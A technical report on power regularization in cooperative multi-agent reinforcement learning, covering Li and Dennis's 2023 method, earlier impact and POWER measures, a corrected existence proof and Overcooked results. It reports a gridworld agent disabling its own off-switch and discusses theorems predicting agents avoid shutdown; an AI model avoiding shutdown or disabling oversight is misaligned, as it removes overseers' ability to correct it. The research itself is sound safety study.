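# Power regularization in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

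## Background: teams of learning agents and earlier measures of power

Power regularization is a way of training a team of AI agents so that each one earns reward for the team's task while limiting how much harm any teammate could do to it by acting badly. Li and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, presented at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. "Power" here means influence on reward, and the method penalizes the power that others hold over the learning agent. Most earlier work dealt with the power an agent itself has.

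### Learning agents and the games they play

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ per step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. A value function gives the expected return from each state under some policy, and the optimal value function, V*, gives it under the best policy available.

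A Markov game is the version with several agents. All of them act at once, their joint action moves the environment to its next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Agent i tries to maximize

$$U_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is its reward at step t. In a fully cooperative game everyone receives the same reward. The ego agent is the one whose reward is under consideration, and the others are its co-players. A best response is a policy that earns the ego agent the highest expected return while the co-players' policies stay fixed. If every agent's policy is a best response to all the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

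The last two definitions both take the co-players' behavior as given. This is harmless as long as everyone stays on-policy, meaning that everyone follows their usual rule. Li and Dennis use a small factory to show what can go wrong otherwise. A group of agents turns raw material into products by applying a series of steps. The agents can each work alone, carrying out every step, or they can form an assembly line, which is faster because they specialize and work in batches. But if any one agent on the line changes its behavior, production stops.

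Suppose four agents each make one unit an hour working alone, but six units an hour in total when they work together on a line. Training on task reward (the reward for doing the job itself) leads them to form the line because it produces more. The line is also a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that left to work alone would cut the team's output from six units to one. But if one agent breaks down, the line makes nothing, while agents working alone would still make three units. Each agent on the line is therefore a single point of failure, and the task return doesn't reflect this as long as every agent does its job.

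The line may still be the better choice. With a 10% chance each hour that one agent stops, it averages 5.4 units against 3.9 for the solo workers. Li and Dennis present the choice as a trade-off that depends on how much the designer minds the hours with no output. They also point out that the cause of the stoppage makes little difference to the rest of the team. A malfunction, an attacker who has taken over one agent and a teammate whose incentives have changed are usually treated as separate problems, but in each case the other agents face a co-player going off-policy.

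### Penalizing an agent's own impact

Attainable utility preservation, the first of the earlier methods, was motivated by a different concern, that designers might specify the wrong reward. A factory robot with a slightly wrong reward function might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggested keeping the robot able to pursue many goals besides its current one. Breaking equipment would interfere with many of these goals, probably including the correct one.

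The designer supplies the primary reward R, a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and an action ∅ that means "do nothing". For each auxiliary reward, let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the return the agent could get on $R_i$ if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible for $R_i$. The agent then trains on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

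The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The denominator removes the arbitrary scale of those goals, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The absolute value penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If the designers would switch the agent off when it does nothing, then hiding from them raises its ability to achieve almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

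Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves from cell to cell. In each, the agent could cause a side effect, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers, so they carried no information about crates or humans, but as few as five were enough to produce cautious behavior. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed one test by disabling its own off-switch. It compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for a single step, and since the agent could still disable the switch one step later, the comparison showed hardly any change. Turner (2022) later reported cautious behavior in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

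In the gridworlds where the agent had to reach a goal cell, it never finished the task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, which removed the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, and the penalty for that loss exceeded the task's reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But whatever the weight, the penalty restrains what the agent itself can do, and an agent trained this way could still work on the assembly line and depend on everyone else there.

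### POWER, and what the theorems about it show

Attainable utility preservation compares one action with inaction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a measure of how powerful an agent is in a given state. They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and so averaged the optimal value of a state over many possible reward functions R, drawn from a distribution D:

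$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. In a state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state, the extra option raises POWER to 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

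But this ordering depends on D. If D puts all the reward on shutdown, then shutdown has the most POWER. The theorems are therefore about "most" reward functions, which are counted by starting from any distribution and swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way. If the options at one state include a relabeled copy of the options at another, then across the swapped versions the first state has more POWER than the second at least as often as it has less. Turner and colleagues proved similar results about which actions are optimal, and concluded that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

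The philosopher David Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting states. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. If that is a real prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents retire. If instead a sensible agent would see that entering Dreamland amounts to being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do about shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent maximizes the values it has, not rearrangements of them. For example, a decent person isn't close to robbing an old lady just because there are many ways to harm her and only one way to help her across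 the street.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial reply, proving that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to pick a branch of a decision tree that offers everything the other branch does and more. Tarsney concedes that real options often can't be ranked this way without knowing the agent's goals, and expects the result to be more predictive when an agent could gain near-absolute power. It seems doubtful that this answers Thorstad's point, because Tarsney's random goals are also symmetric across outcomes, and the dispute is over whether training produces goals that are even roughly symmetric.

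Turner's views have moved closer to those of the critics. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to agents that don't act optimally. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the original theorems. He called the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because of its unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

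These criticisms concern the prediction that agents will seek power. They don't undermine POWER as a measure, and someone who wants to limit power in a team needs a way to measure it more than a prediction.

### POWER with several players

The single-agent definition doesn't account for teammates. In 2021 Stavrianos, in a project under Turner's mentorship, extended it to games with several players, starting with the example of a team project. How well you can expect to do, whatever your goal for the project, depends on your teammates. You can expect to do as well as anyone could if they carry out your every wish, and very badly if they sabotage you. Usually they are somewhere in between, pursuing goals of their own.

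So a player's POWER has to depend on what the others are doing. The formal setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player i first receives a random goal $\theta_i$ and then all players act at once. With the players' strategies σ held fixed,

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\theta_i, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions under their strategies. In words, it is the best reward a player could expect against what the others actually do, averaged over the goals the player might have.

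The theorem is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, their POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and the first wins a point from the second if the faces match and loses one if they differ, so c is 0. If both always show heads, the first player wins and has a POWER of 1. The second loses but could win by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1. The sum is 2 because the second player's mistake counts twice, as a gain for the first player and as something the second could still correct. If both toss their coins at random, neither can improve on 0, so the sum is 0. Stavrianos interprets this as a scarcity of power, meaning that as players get better, one player's gain tends to be another's loss.

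A commenter on the post was "a bit underwhelmed", arguing that playing a zero-sum game better obviously leaves the others less room to get what they want, and that neither the definition nor the theorem seemed to add any insight. Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious beforehand. An earlier attempt had wrongly defined power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, and Turner had at first disbelieved the theorem, expecting the sum to be constant under all strategies. Turner valued having a proof of the intuitive conclusion that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. The commenter then reread the proof and admitted to having missed the double counting, but still thought one definition and one theorem were weak support for the approach. That seems fair, and the support is weaker still for cooperative teams, since teammates with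 a shared reward are about as far from a constant-sum game as players can be.

Later gridworld experiments placed a "human" agent and an "AI" agent on a 3×3 grid, which gives 81 joint positions. The human agent learned first, while the AI agent moved at random. The AI agent then learned the best reply to each of the human agent's frozen policies. This setup was meant to mimic an AI that learns far faster than people do. When the two agents had unrelated goals, their POWERs across the 81 positions had a correlation of about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, even though neither could block the other's movement. With the experimenters' method of varying the goals, this conflict disappeared only when the correlation between the two agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

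When the two agents had identical goals, the human agent's POWER instead rose when the AI agent had more options. It was slightly higher when the AI agent was in the central cell and the human agent was in a corner than when their positions were swapped. By this measure, an agent should give power to a teammate that shares its goals. The same reasoning underlies the assembly line, and in both cases it leaves out the chance that the teammate breaks down or turns hostile.

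None of these works trained agents to guard against that. Attainable utility preservation restrains an agent's own power, and the studies of POWER measure power without limiting it. Li and Dennis found earlier research on power in multi-agent systems that used graph theory or symbolic models. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied power in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policies, or trained such a team to limit the power its members hold over one another.

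## The 2023 proposal: measuring and penalizing a teammate's power

Li and Dennis, of MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, were finalists for the conference's best student paper award, according to AAMAS's *Best Paper and Demonstration Awards*. They offer a measure of power that a learning algorithm can use, an objective built on that measure, and a proof that a team always has policies in equilibrium under that objective. They don't try to settle what power is or how a society should distribute it.

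### 1-step adversarial power

The measure is how much worse the ego agent would do if a co-player spent one step trying to hurt it. Let i be the ego agent, j the co-player, s the current state and π everyone's policies. Then j's power over i is

$$\text{power}(i,j\,|\,s,\pi) = \Big(r + \mathbb{E}\big[U_i^{\text{task}}(s',\pi)\big]\Big) - \min_{a_j \in A_j}\Big(r_{a_j} + \mathbb{E}\big[U_i^{\text{task}}(s'_{a_j},\pi)\big]\Big).$$

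The first bracket is what i can expect if everyone follows their usual policy, which is the reward r for this step plus the task return from the next state s′ onward. In the second bracket, j alone switches to some action $a_j$ for one step. This gives i the reward $r_{a_j}$ and leads to a different state, $s'_{a_j}$, from which everyone follows their usual policy again. The minimum selects the action that is worst for i. It only has to cover individual actions, because a random mixture of actions can't do more harm than the most harmful action in it.

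Li and Dennis call this quantity 1-step adversarial power. It is never negative, and it is measured relative to what j could have done instead. In their example, two players each choose X, Y or Z. Player 2 gets −10, −9 or −8 depending only on its own choice, so player 1 has no power over it. Similarly, a co-player has no power over the ego agent if every action the co-player can take makes the ego agent lose 10 points. The co-player causes the loss, but the loss was inevitable. Li and Dennis compare this to the difficulties philosophers and computer scientists have had in defining blame.

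A teammate whose usual policy is already as harmful as possible also has no power under this measure, since it can't do any worse by deviating. The measure captures the added harm a teammate could do by changing its behavior, not how good or bad that behavior is now. That seems reasonable for a penalty, because the task return already reflects what teammates usually do.

The measure's limit to one-step deviations matters more. The measure includes any lasting damage from a single wrong move, because the return from $s'_{a_j}$ includes everything that happens later, but it can understate the harm from a deviation that continues for several steps. For example, if a factory loses one unit for each step that a machine stands idle, it loses far more than one unit when the machine breaks down for the whole day, but the machine's power at any step is only one. Li and Dennis leave multi-step deviations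 to future work.

### Turning the measure into a penalty

The 2023 proposal penalizes the ego agent for what its teammates could do to it. By contrast, attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for what its own actions change, and POWER measures an agent's own ability to achieve goals. The ego agent has no control over its teammates' actions, so it can only lower the penalty by moving into situations where a teammate's bad action would harm it less, for instance by working alone instead of on an assembly line. It is not penalized for the power it holds over its teammates. If the whole team shares one reward, the teammates' own objectives penalize that power, so they have a reason to depend on the ego agent less.

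One penalty can cover breakdowns, attacks and changed incentives because the minimum is taken over every action available to j. If j departs from its policy for one step, for any reason, i's expected loss is at most power(i, j). However, this means the penalty assumes that any teammate might take the most harmful action available. A broken machine rarely does so, and a designer who worries only about breakdowns would therefore want a smaller penalty than one who worries about attackers.

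The power-regularized objective subtracts the power that the co-players hold over the ego agent, added up over all the steps from state s onward:

$$U_i(\pi|s) = U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi|s) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{power}(i,j\,|\,s_t,\pi)\Big].$$

N is the number of agents, and λ sets the weight of power relative to task reward. With two agents, the inner average is the other agent's power. With more, a rule has to combine the co-players' powers. Li and Dennis used the mean in their experiments but left open which rule is best.

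The mean is an odd choice for a method meant to prevent concentrations of power. In a team of four, suppose one teammate could make the ego agent lose 30 points and the other two could make it lose none. The mean is 10, the same as if each of the three could make it lose 10. The maximum would be 30 in the first case and 10 in the second, which better matches the worry about single points of failure.

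### Two games with one step

Li and Dennis's smallest example is the Attack-Defense game, in which two players each choose X, Y or Z once. X earns 3, or 0 if the other player chooses Z. Y earns 2 whatever the other player does. Z always earns 0, so its only use is to attack the other player. No player who cares about its own reward would choose Z, so agents trained on task reward both play X and each earn 3.

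A player that chooses X would lose all 3 points if the other player went off-policy and chose Z. The other player's power over it is therefore 3, and the power-regularized value of X is 3 − 3λ. The value of Y stays at 2. When λ is above 1/3, the agent prefers Y, the safe action, and gives up one point of reward.

A larger version has a range of compromises. The player can choose any action from A to E, and a sixth action, F, is the attack.

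| Action | Usual reward | Reward under attack | Other player's power | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 2/3 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Each move down the table lowers the reward by half a point, but removes less power than the move before it. The move from A to B removes 2.5 points of power, so it is worthwhile when 2.5λ > 0.5, or λ > 0.2. The later moves remove 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5 points, so they need a λ above 0.4, 2/3 and 1 respectively.

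The last row should make a designer suspicious. D earns as much as E under attack and more than E the rest of the time, so there is no situation in which E is the better choice, and yet E wins when λ is above 1. The reason is easier to see if we write the value of an action in a one-step game as

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{usual reward} + \lambda\times\text{reward under attack}.$$

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two outcomes. If λ is above 1, the usual reward has a negative weight, so the agent gains by doing worse when nobody attacks.

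Between those limits, changing λ moves the agent gradually from trusting its co-player completely to assuming the worst. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar range by having each player respond to the worst behavior within a set distance of what the others actually do. A distance of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, while a large enough distance leads each player to adopt a "security strategy", the one with the best guaranteed outcome.

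In their example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the street. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which goes very badly if the family steps out anyway. With security strategies, the car stops and the family also waits, so neither moves. The sensible outcome, in which the car slows down and the family waits, appears only at a moderate level of robustness. Their experiments also found that robustness often raised all players' payoffs, which is unexpected given the Attack-Defense games, where safety always reduces payoffs.

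### Why the penalty applies in every state

Li and Dennis point out that, in a longer game, training each agent to maximize its objective only from the initial state $s_0$ goes wrong as soon as an agent deviates.

Suppose the best policy under this objective is for every agent to work alone, but one agent does something harmful that puts the team in a state it would never otherwise reach. What the agents do in that state doesn't affect the return from $s_0$ under usual behavior. It only affects the second bracket of the power formula, which is the task return after the worst deviation, and a higher return there means lower power. So the objective at $s_0$ favors whatever earns the most task reward in the new state, without penalizing the power that teammates hold there.

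The agents would therefore return to the assembly line with the agent that has just failed. The measure allows for one deviation followed by a return to normal, so it treats the teammate as completely reliable afterwards. Li and Dennis write that the ego agent would "gain trust in potentially adversarial coplayers", although a failure should reduce its trust.

Their remedy is to require the policy to be optimal from every state, including those reachable only through a deviation. They call a policy a power-regularized best response if, for every state s, no other policy would give agent i a higher $U_i(\pi|s)$ with the co-players' policies held fixed. A power regularizing equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a power-regularized best response to the others. They prove that every finite, discrete Markov game has one, for any λ.

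### The existence proof

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if the players may randomize. But the power penalty violates the theorem's assumption that each combination of actions has a fixed payoff, which makes the value of a random mixture the average of the values of its parts.

For example, suppose an agent carries a box through either the left or the right door and earns 1 point unless its teammate blocks that door. If it always goes left, the teammate could take away the whole point. If it tosses a coin, blocking either door would take away only half a point on average. With λ = 0.5, always using the same door has a value of 0.5, but the coin toss has a value of 0.75. The payoff depends on the agent's probabilities as well as the door it ends up using, so Nash's theorem no longer applies directly.

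Li and Dennis get around this by defining another game, the p-adversarial game, whose rules include the threat of sabotage. The game starts at a chosen state s and randomly selects one agent i as the ego agent, the only one who earns rewards. With probability p, it also randomly selects a time step and a co-player j, and for that step an adversary acts in j's place and tries to minimize i's return. Payoffs in this game are ordinary expected rewards, so Nash's theorem applies.

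The proof next shows that, for p = λ, agent i's expected return in the p-adversarial game equals its power-regularized objective in the original game. It works backward from the end, where no decisions remain and the two are trivially equal. At each earlier step, it accounts for that step's reward and a λ/T chance that the adversary acts then, where T is the number of steps.

Finally, they construct the policies state by state, again starting from the end. In each state they choose a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing its action probabilities in that state alone. Because the two games have equal values, they conclude that these policies form a power regularizing equilibrium.

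### Checking the proof

Two steps of this proof don't hold as printed, and one of them affects the theorem. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own.

The smaller problem is that p should equal λT, not λ. With the discount factor γ set to 1, as the proof does in effect, an adversary that acts at step t reduces agent i's return by the power that the co-player holds at that step. The adversary acts at each step with probability p/T, so the expected return in the p-adversarial game is the task return minus p/T times the sum of the powers. The objective subtracts λ times the same sum, so the two are equal when p/T = λ.

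When T = 1, the objective and the game's value are the same if p = λ. If a step earns 10 points that the teammate could destroy, the objective is 10 − 10λ and the game's value is 10 − 10p. With two such steps, the teammate has a power of 10 at each, so the objective is 20 − 20λ, but the adversary acts at most once, so the game's value is 20 − 10p. For λ = 0.25, the objective is 15, while the game's value is 17.5 if p = 0.25 and 15 if p = 0.5. The error in the printed proof is in the last line of the algebra, where the current step's power has a weight of λ/T on one side and λ on the other.

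With the corrected value, the chance of sabotage is λ per step, which matches the rate in SBPR, one of the two training methods. But p is a probability and can't be more than 1, so the construction only works for λ up to 1/T, which is 0.01 in a game of 100 steps.

Beyond this limit the objective may no longer be an average over possible outcomes, and it can favor absurd behavior. Suppose a job takes ten steps and earns 10 points at the end, and a teammate could ruin it at any step. The teammate's power is 10 at every step, so with λ = 0.2 the total penalty is 20 and the job has a value of −10. Refusing to work has a value of 0, so the agent would refuse, although working never leaves it worse off even if the teammate ruins the job. The same fault makes E beat D in the larger Attack-Defense game, and in long games it can occur at a much smaller λ.

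The more serious problem is that the proof finds policies that are best one state at a time, while the definition requires a whole policy that is best from every state. For ordinary returns the two amount to the same thing. For the power-regularized objective they don't. Let λ = 0.5, and suppose that a teammate's usual move ends the game with 10 points. If it deviates, the game continues in a second state, where the ego agent has two options:

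- a risky action, which earns 3, or 0 if the teammate sabotages it
- a safe action, which earns 2, or 1.9 if the teammate sabotages it

Evaluated from the second state, the risky action has a value of 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the safe action has a value of 2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.95, so the safe action is better. Evaluated from the start, the second state matters only as the result of the teammate's worst deviation. If the ego agent would take the risky action there, the teammate's power at the start is 10 − 3 = 7 and the objective is 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 6.5. If it would take the safe action, the power is 10 − 2 = 8 and the objective is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the risky action is better when evaluated from the start.

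No policy can be best from both states, so the ego agent has no power-regularized best response. A different teammate policy cannot produce an equilibrium either. If the two agents share the reward, the teammate's best policy is always to end the game at 10 and never to sabotage, whatever the ego agent does. This game therefore has no power regularizing equilibrium under the printed definition, and the theorem as stated is false.

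The conflict comes from the same effect that led Li and Dennis to require optimality in every state. At the start, the agent's best plan is to trust its teammate after a deviation, but once the deviation has happened, it does better by being careful. Requiring the agent to act optimally at both points doesn't remove the conflict.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, deal with it in investment problems, where the plan that is best by today's judgment may not be best by a later one. They treat one decision-maker as a series of players, each controlling only the action at a single moment. In equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action if the later players stick to the plan. *Variance strikes back* (2025) extends this approach to games between several agents, each of which has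 to choose a strategy compatible with those of its future selves.

The same change repairs the theorem. In a local version of the power regularizing equilibrium, no agent can improve its objective at any state by changing its action probabilities in that state alone. Such an equilibrium exists for every λ ≥ 0, and the proof doesn't need the p-adversarial game.

Start from the last step and work backward, counting the time left as part of the state. At each state the later policies are then already settled. For a joint action a, let $Q_i(a)$ be agent i's reward plus its later task return, and let $P_i(a)$ be the expected sum of the later power terms. If x stands for all the agents' action probabilities in this state, agent i's objective is

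$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_x[Q_i(a)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x[P_i(a)] + \frac{\lambda}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\min_{a_j}\mathbb{E}_{x_{-j}}\big[Q_i(a_j,a_{-j})\big].$$

The first two terms are linear in agent i's own probabilities. The last is a sum of minimums of linear functions, so it is concave, meaning that a mixture of two strategies has at least the average of their values, as with the two doors. The whole objective is therefore concave in those probabilities, even when λ is above 1 and the first term has a negative weight.

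A 1965 theorem by Rosen guarantees an equilibrium if the players choose from a closed and bounded convex set, and if each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own strategy. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) restates the theorem and proves it with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Action probabilities form such a set, and the objective above meets the payoff conditions. So every state has a local equilibrium, and the backward construction can continue to the start of the game.

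In the local equilibrium of the example with the risky and safe actions, the teammate ends the game at 10, and the ego agent would choose the safe action if the teammate ever deviated. Li and Dennis wanted the every-state requirement to produce this caution after a failure.

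## Two training methods and what the 2023 experiments found

Li and Dennis present two algorithms for training agents with the power penalty. In Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), a teammate occasionally commits sabotage during training, so the ego agent experiences the damage. In Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), the teammate behaves normally, but the ego agent loses reward at every step in proportion to an estimate of the teammate's power.

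### What both methods need

Each agent has its own neural network, with one output for the policy and another for the value function. The agents train together but don't share weights. Both methods use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

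Both methods also need to know the co-player's most harmful action. A program can try all the actions if there are only a few, but not if there are very many. Li and Dennis therefore train a separate policy, the adversary, to find the worst one. It takes over co-player j for a single step, and its reward is

$$V_i(s) - r_i - \gamma V_i(s'),$$

which is how far the ego agent's expected return falls as a result. The first term is the same whatever the adversary does, so it doesn't affect which action is best. It removes the large differences in value between starting states, which would otherwise hide the effect of a single action. Each agent needs an adversary for every co-player, so a team of N agents needs N(N − 1) of them.

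The harm from a sabotaged move may only appear many steps later. Measuring it by playing every episode to its end would be slow and noisy, so both methods use the value function's estimate for the state after the move.

That estimate is unreliable in states the agents never visit, and a cooperating team rarely visits states in which an agent has just sabotaged the task. Training episodes therefore start from random states, which lets the agents practice recovering from sabotage. Random starts also help in games that give a reward only after a long sequence of correct moves, because an agent that starts near the end of the sequence reaches the reward sooner.

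### SBPR and PRIM step by step

SBPR chooses an ego agent i and a co-player j at the start of each episode. At every step, the adversary picks j's action with probability λ, and otherwise j follows its usual policy. Only i learns from the episode. The agents then swap roles, the adversaries train against the updated agents, and the cycle repeats. SBPR is close to the p-adversarial game in the existence proof, but the adversary can intervene more than once in an episode.

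With PRIM, the simulator computes each step twice from the same state, once with the action j actually took and once with the adversary's action. If these lead to rewards r and $r_{\text{adv}}$ and to next states s′ and $s'_{\text{adv}}$, the estimate of j's power over i is

$$\big(r + \gamma V_i(s')\big) - \big(r_{\text{adv}} + \gamma V_i(s'_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

The ego agent receives its task reward minus λ times this estimate, and the episode continues from s′ as if the sabotage had never happened.

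The estimate uses the actions the agents took at that step, not an average over the actions their policies might choose. PPO learns by comparing actions, and an average would be the same for every action the ego agent could take in that state, so PPO couldn't learn from it which actions expose the agent to harm.

PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state after trying out the sabotage, which is easy in a game but impossible in a working factory. Li and Dennis suggest that a learned model of the environment could eventually replace the simulator. SBPR doesn't need to rewind anything, but it actually carries out the sabotage, so few people would want to run it on factory equipment either.

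### The same value equation

PRIM's pseudocode has only one value function per agent, and it learns from the penalized reward. Li and Dennis don't discuss the consequences, so the analysis here is this report's reading of the pseudocode.

Let "normal" stand for $r + \gamma V(s')$ and "sabotaged" for $r_{\text{adv}} + \gamma V(s'_{\text{adv}})$. PRIM subtracts λ times the difference between them, so on average the value of a state is

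$$V = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{normal outcome}) + \lambda\,(\text{sabotaged outcome}).$$

In SBPR, sabotage happens with probability λ, which leads to the same equation. With two agents, the methods therefore have the same target.

This objective differs slightly from the one Li and Dennis define, which measures a deviation's harm by the task return lost, as if everyone were reliable afterwards. Here, the value of the state after the sabotage includes the threat of more sabotage, so the agent remains careful after a failure.

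This removes the conflict in the earlier example with no equilibrium, where λ is 0.5 and the ego agent chooses between a risky and a safe action after its teammate deviates. After the deviation, the risky action is still worth 1.5 and the safe one 1.95. From the start state, planning to take the risky action is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.75, and planning to take the safe one is worth 5.975, so the safe action is better from both states.

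More generally, if λ is between 0 and 1, raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one. An agent can therefore find a policy that is best from every state by working backward from the last step. With the earlier argument from Rosen's theorem, this gives an equilibrium of the kind Li and Dennis wanted, in which no agent could do better from any state by changing its whole policy. The agent also no longer refuses the ten-step job that a teammate could ruin at any step. With λ = 0.2, the job is worth 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.07, instead of −10.

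Similar equations appear in earlier research on agents that sometimes lose control of their actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), an adversary has a fixed probability of replacing the agent's action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that working backward with the equation finds an optimal policy for such an agent. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) has the version closest to power regularization, in which two agents act together and an adversary may take over either of them.

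SBPR and PRIM have the same average target, so they differ mainly in variance. If λ is 0.0001 and a saboteur could cause a loss of 100,000 points, PRIM subtracts about 10 points at every step where this could happen. SBPR subtracts nothing in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and the full 100,000 in the other. The average is also 10, but the standard deviation is about 1,000. With episodes of 105 steps, SBPR produces about one sabotage every 95 episodes, so a batch of training data may contain none.

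### The small games

Li and Dennis first tested both methods on two games small enough to calculate the best action exactly: the larger Attack-Defense game and Coin Division. In Coin Division, one agent divides five coins among six bins, each of which belongs to a different group of agents. If everyone in a bin's group accepts, the bin yields a reward equal to its number of coins times the size of the group. If anyone rejects, the bin's coins are destroyed. The three other agents each accept 90% of the time. Both methods found the best action in both games for the values of λ they sampled between 0 and 1.

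Coin Division is the only 2023 experiment with more than two agents, and its rules show the weakness of averaging the co-players' powers. If the divider puts all five coins in its own bin, it gets 5 points and nobody has power over it. If it uses the bin it shares with one other agent, it gets 9 points on average, but that agent could destroy all of them. The average power of the three co-players is then only 3, so the shared bin is worth 9 − 3λ. This is more than 5 for any λ below 4/3, so even at λ = 1 the divider would put all its coins in the shared bin.

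### Close-Pot-Far-Pot

The main experiments used a version of Overcooked, a game in which agents on a small grid cook and deliver soups. In the Close-Pot-Far-Pot layout, one agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes and earns 20 points. Each agent can use a shared pot in the middle or a private pot farther away. Neither agent can remove an ingredient from a pot.

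In an episode of 105 steps, the agents can

- form an assembly line at the shared pot and make 7 soups
- have one agent use the shared pot and the other its private pot, and make 9 soups
- each use a private pot and make 8 soups.

The second strategy earns the most but gives the tomato agent power over the onion agent. If the onion agent uses the shared pot, the tomato agent carries a tomato past that pot on its usual route and could spoil the onion soup with one wrong action.

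Li and Dennis ran each main method five times with λ = 0.25. They measured power by trying every action the co-player could take and playing the episode to its end, so the measurements don't depend on PRIM's own estimates. Because this was slow, they did it only once every several hundred training iterations. The table gives averages and standard deviations at the end of training.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
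|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |
| PRIM, trying every action instead of a learned adversary | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 20.3 | 97.4 ± 27.1 |
| PRIM, without subtracting $V_i(s)$ from the adversary's reward | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 80.8 ± 14.5 | 59.1 ± 17.2 |
| PRIM, without the value function's shortcut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

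PRIM lowered the task reward by 10% and the power over each agent by about 60%. The baseline and regularized rewards are in almost the same ratio as 9 soups to 8, which suggests that the baseline agents shared the middle pot, as in the second strategy, while the agents trained with SBPR and PRIM moved to their private pots. Some power remains when agents use private pots, presumably because they share the reward, so a teammate that wastes a step delays its own soups and reduces the ego agent's reward too.

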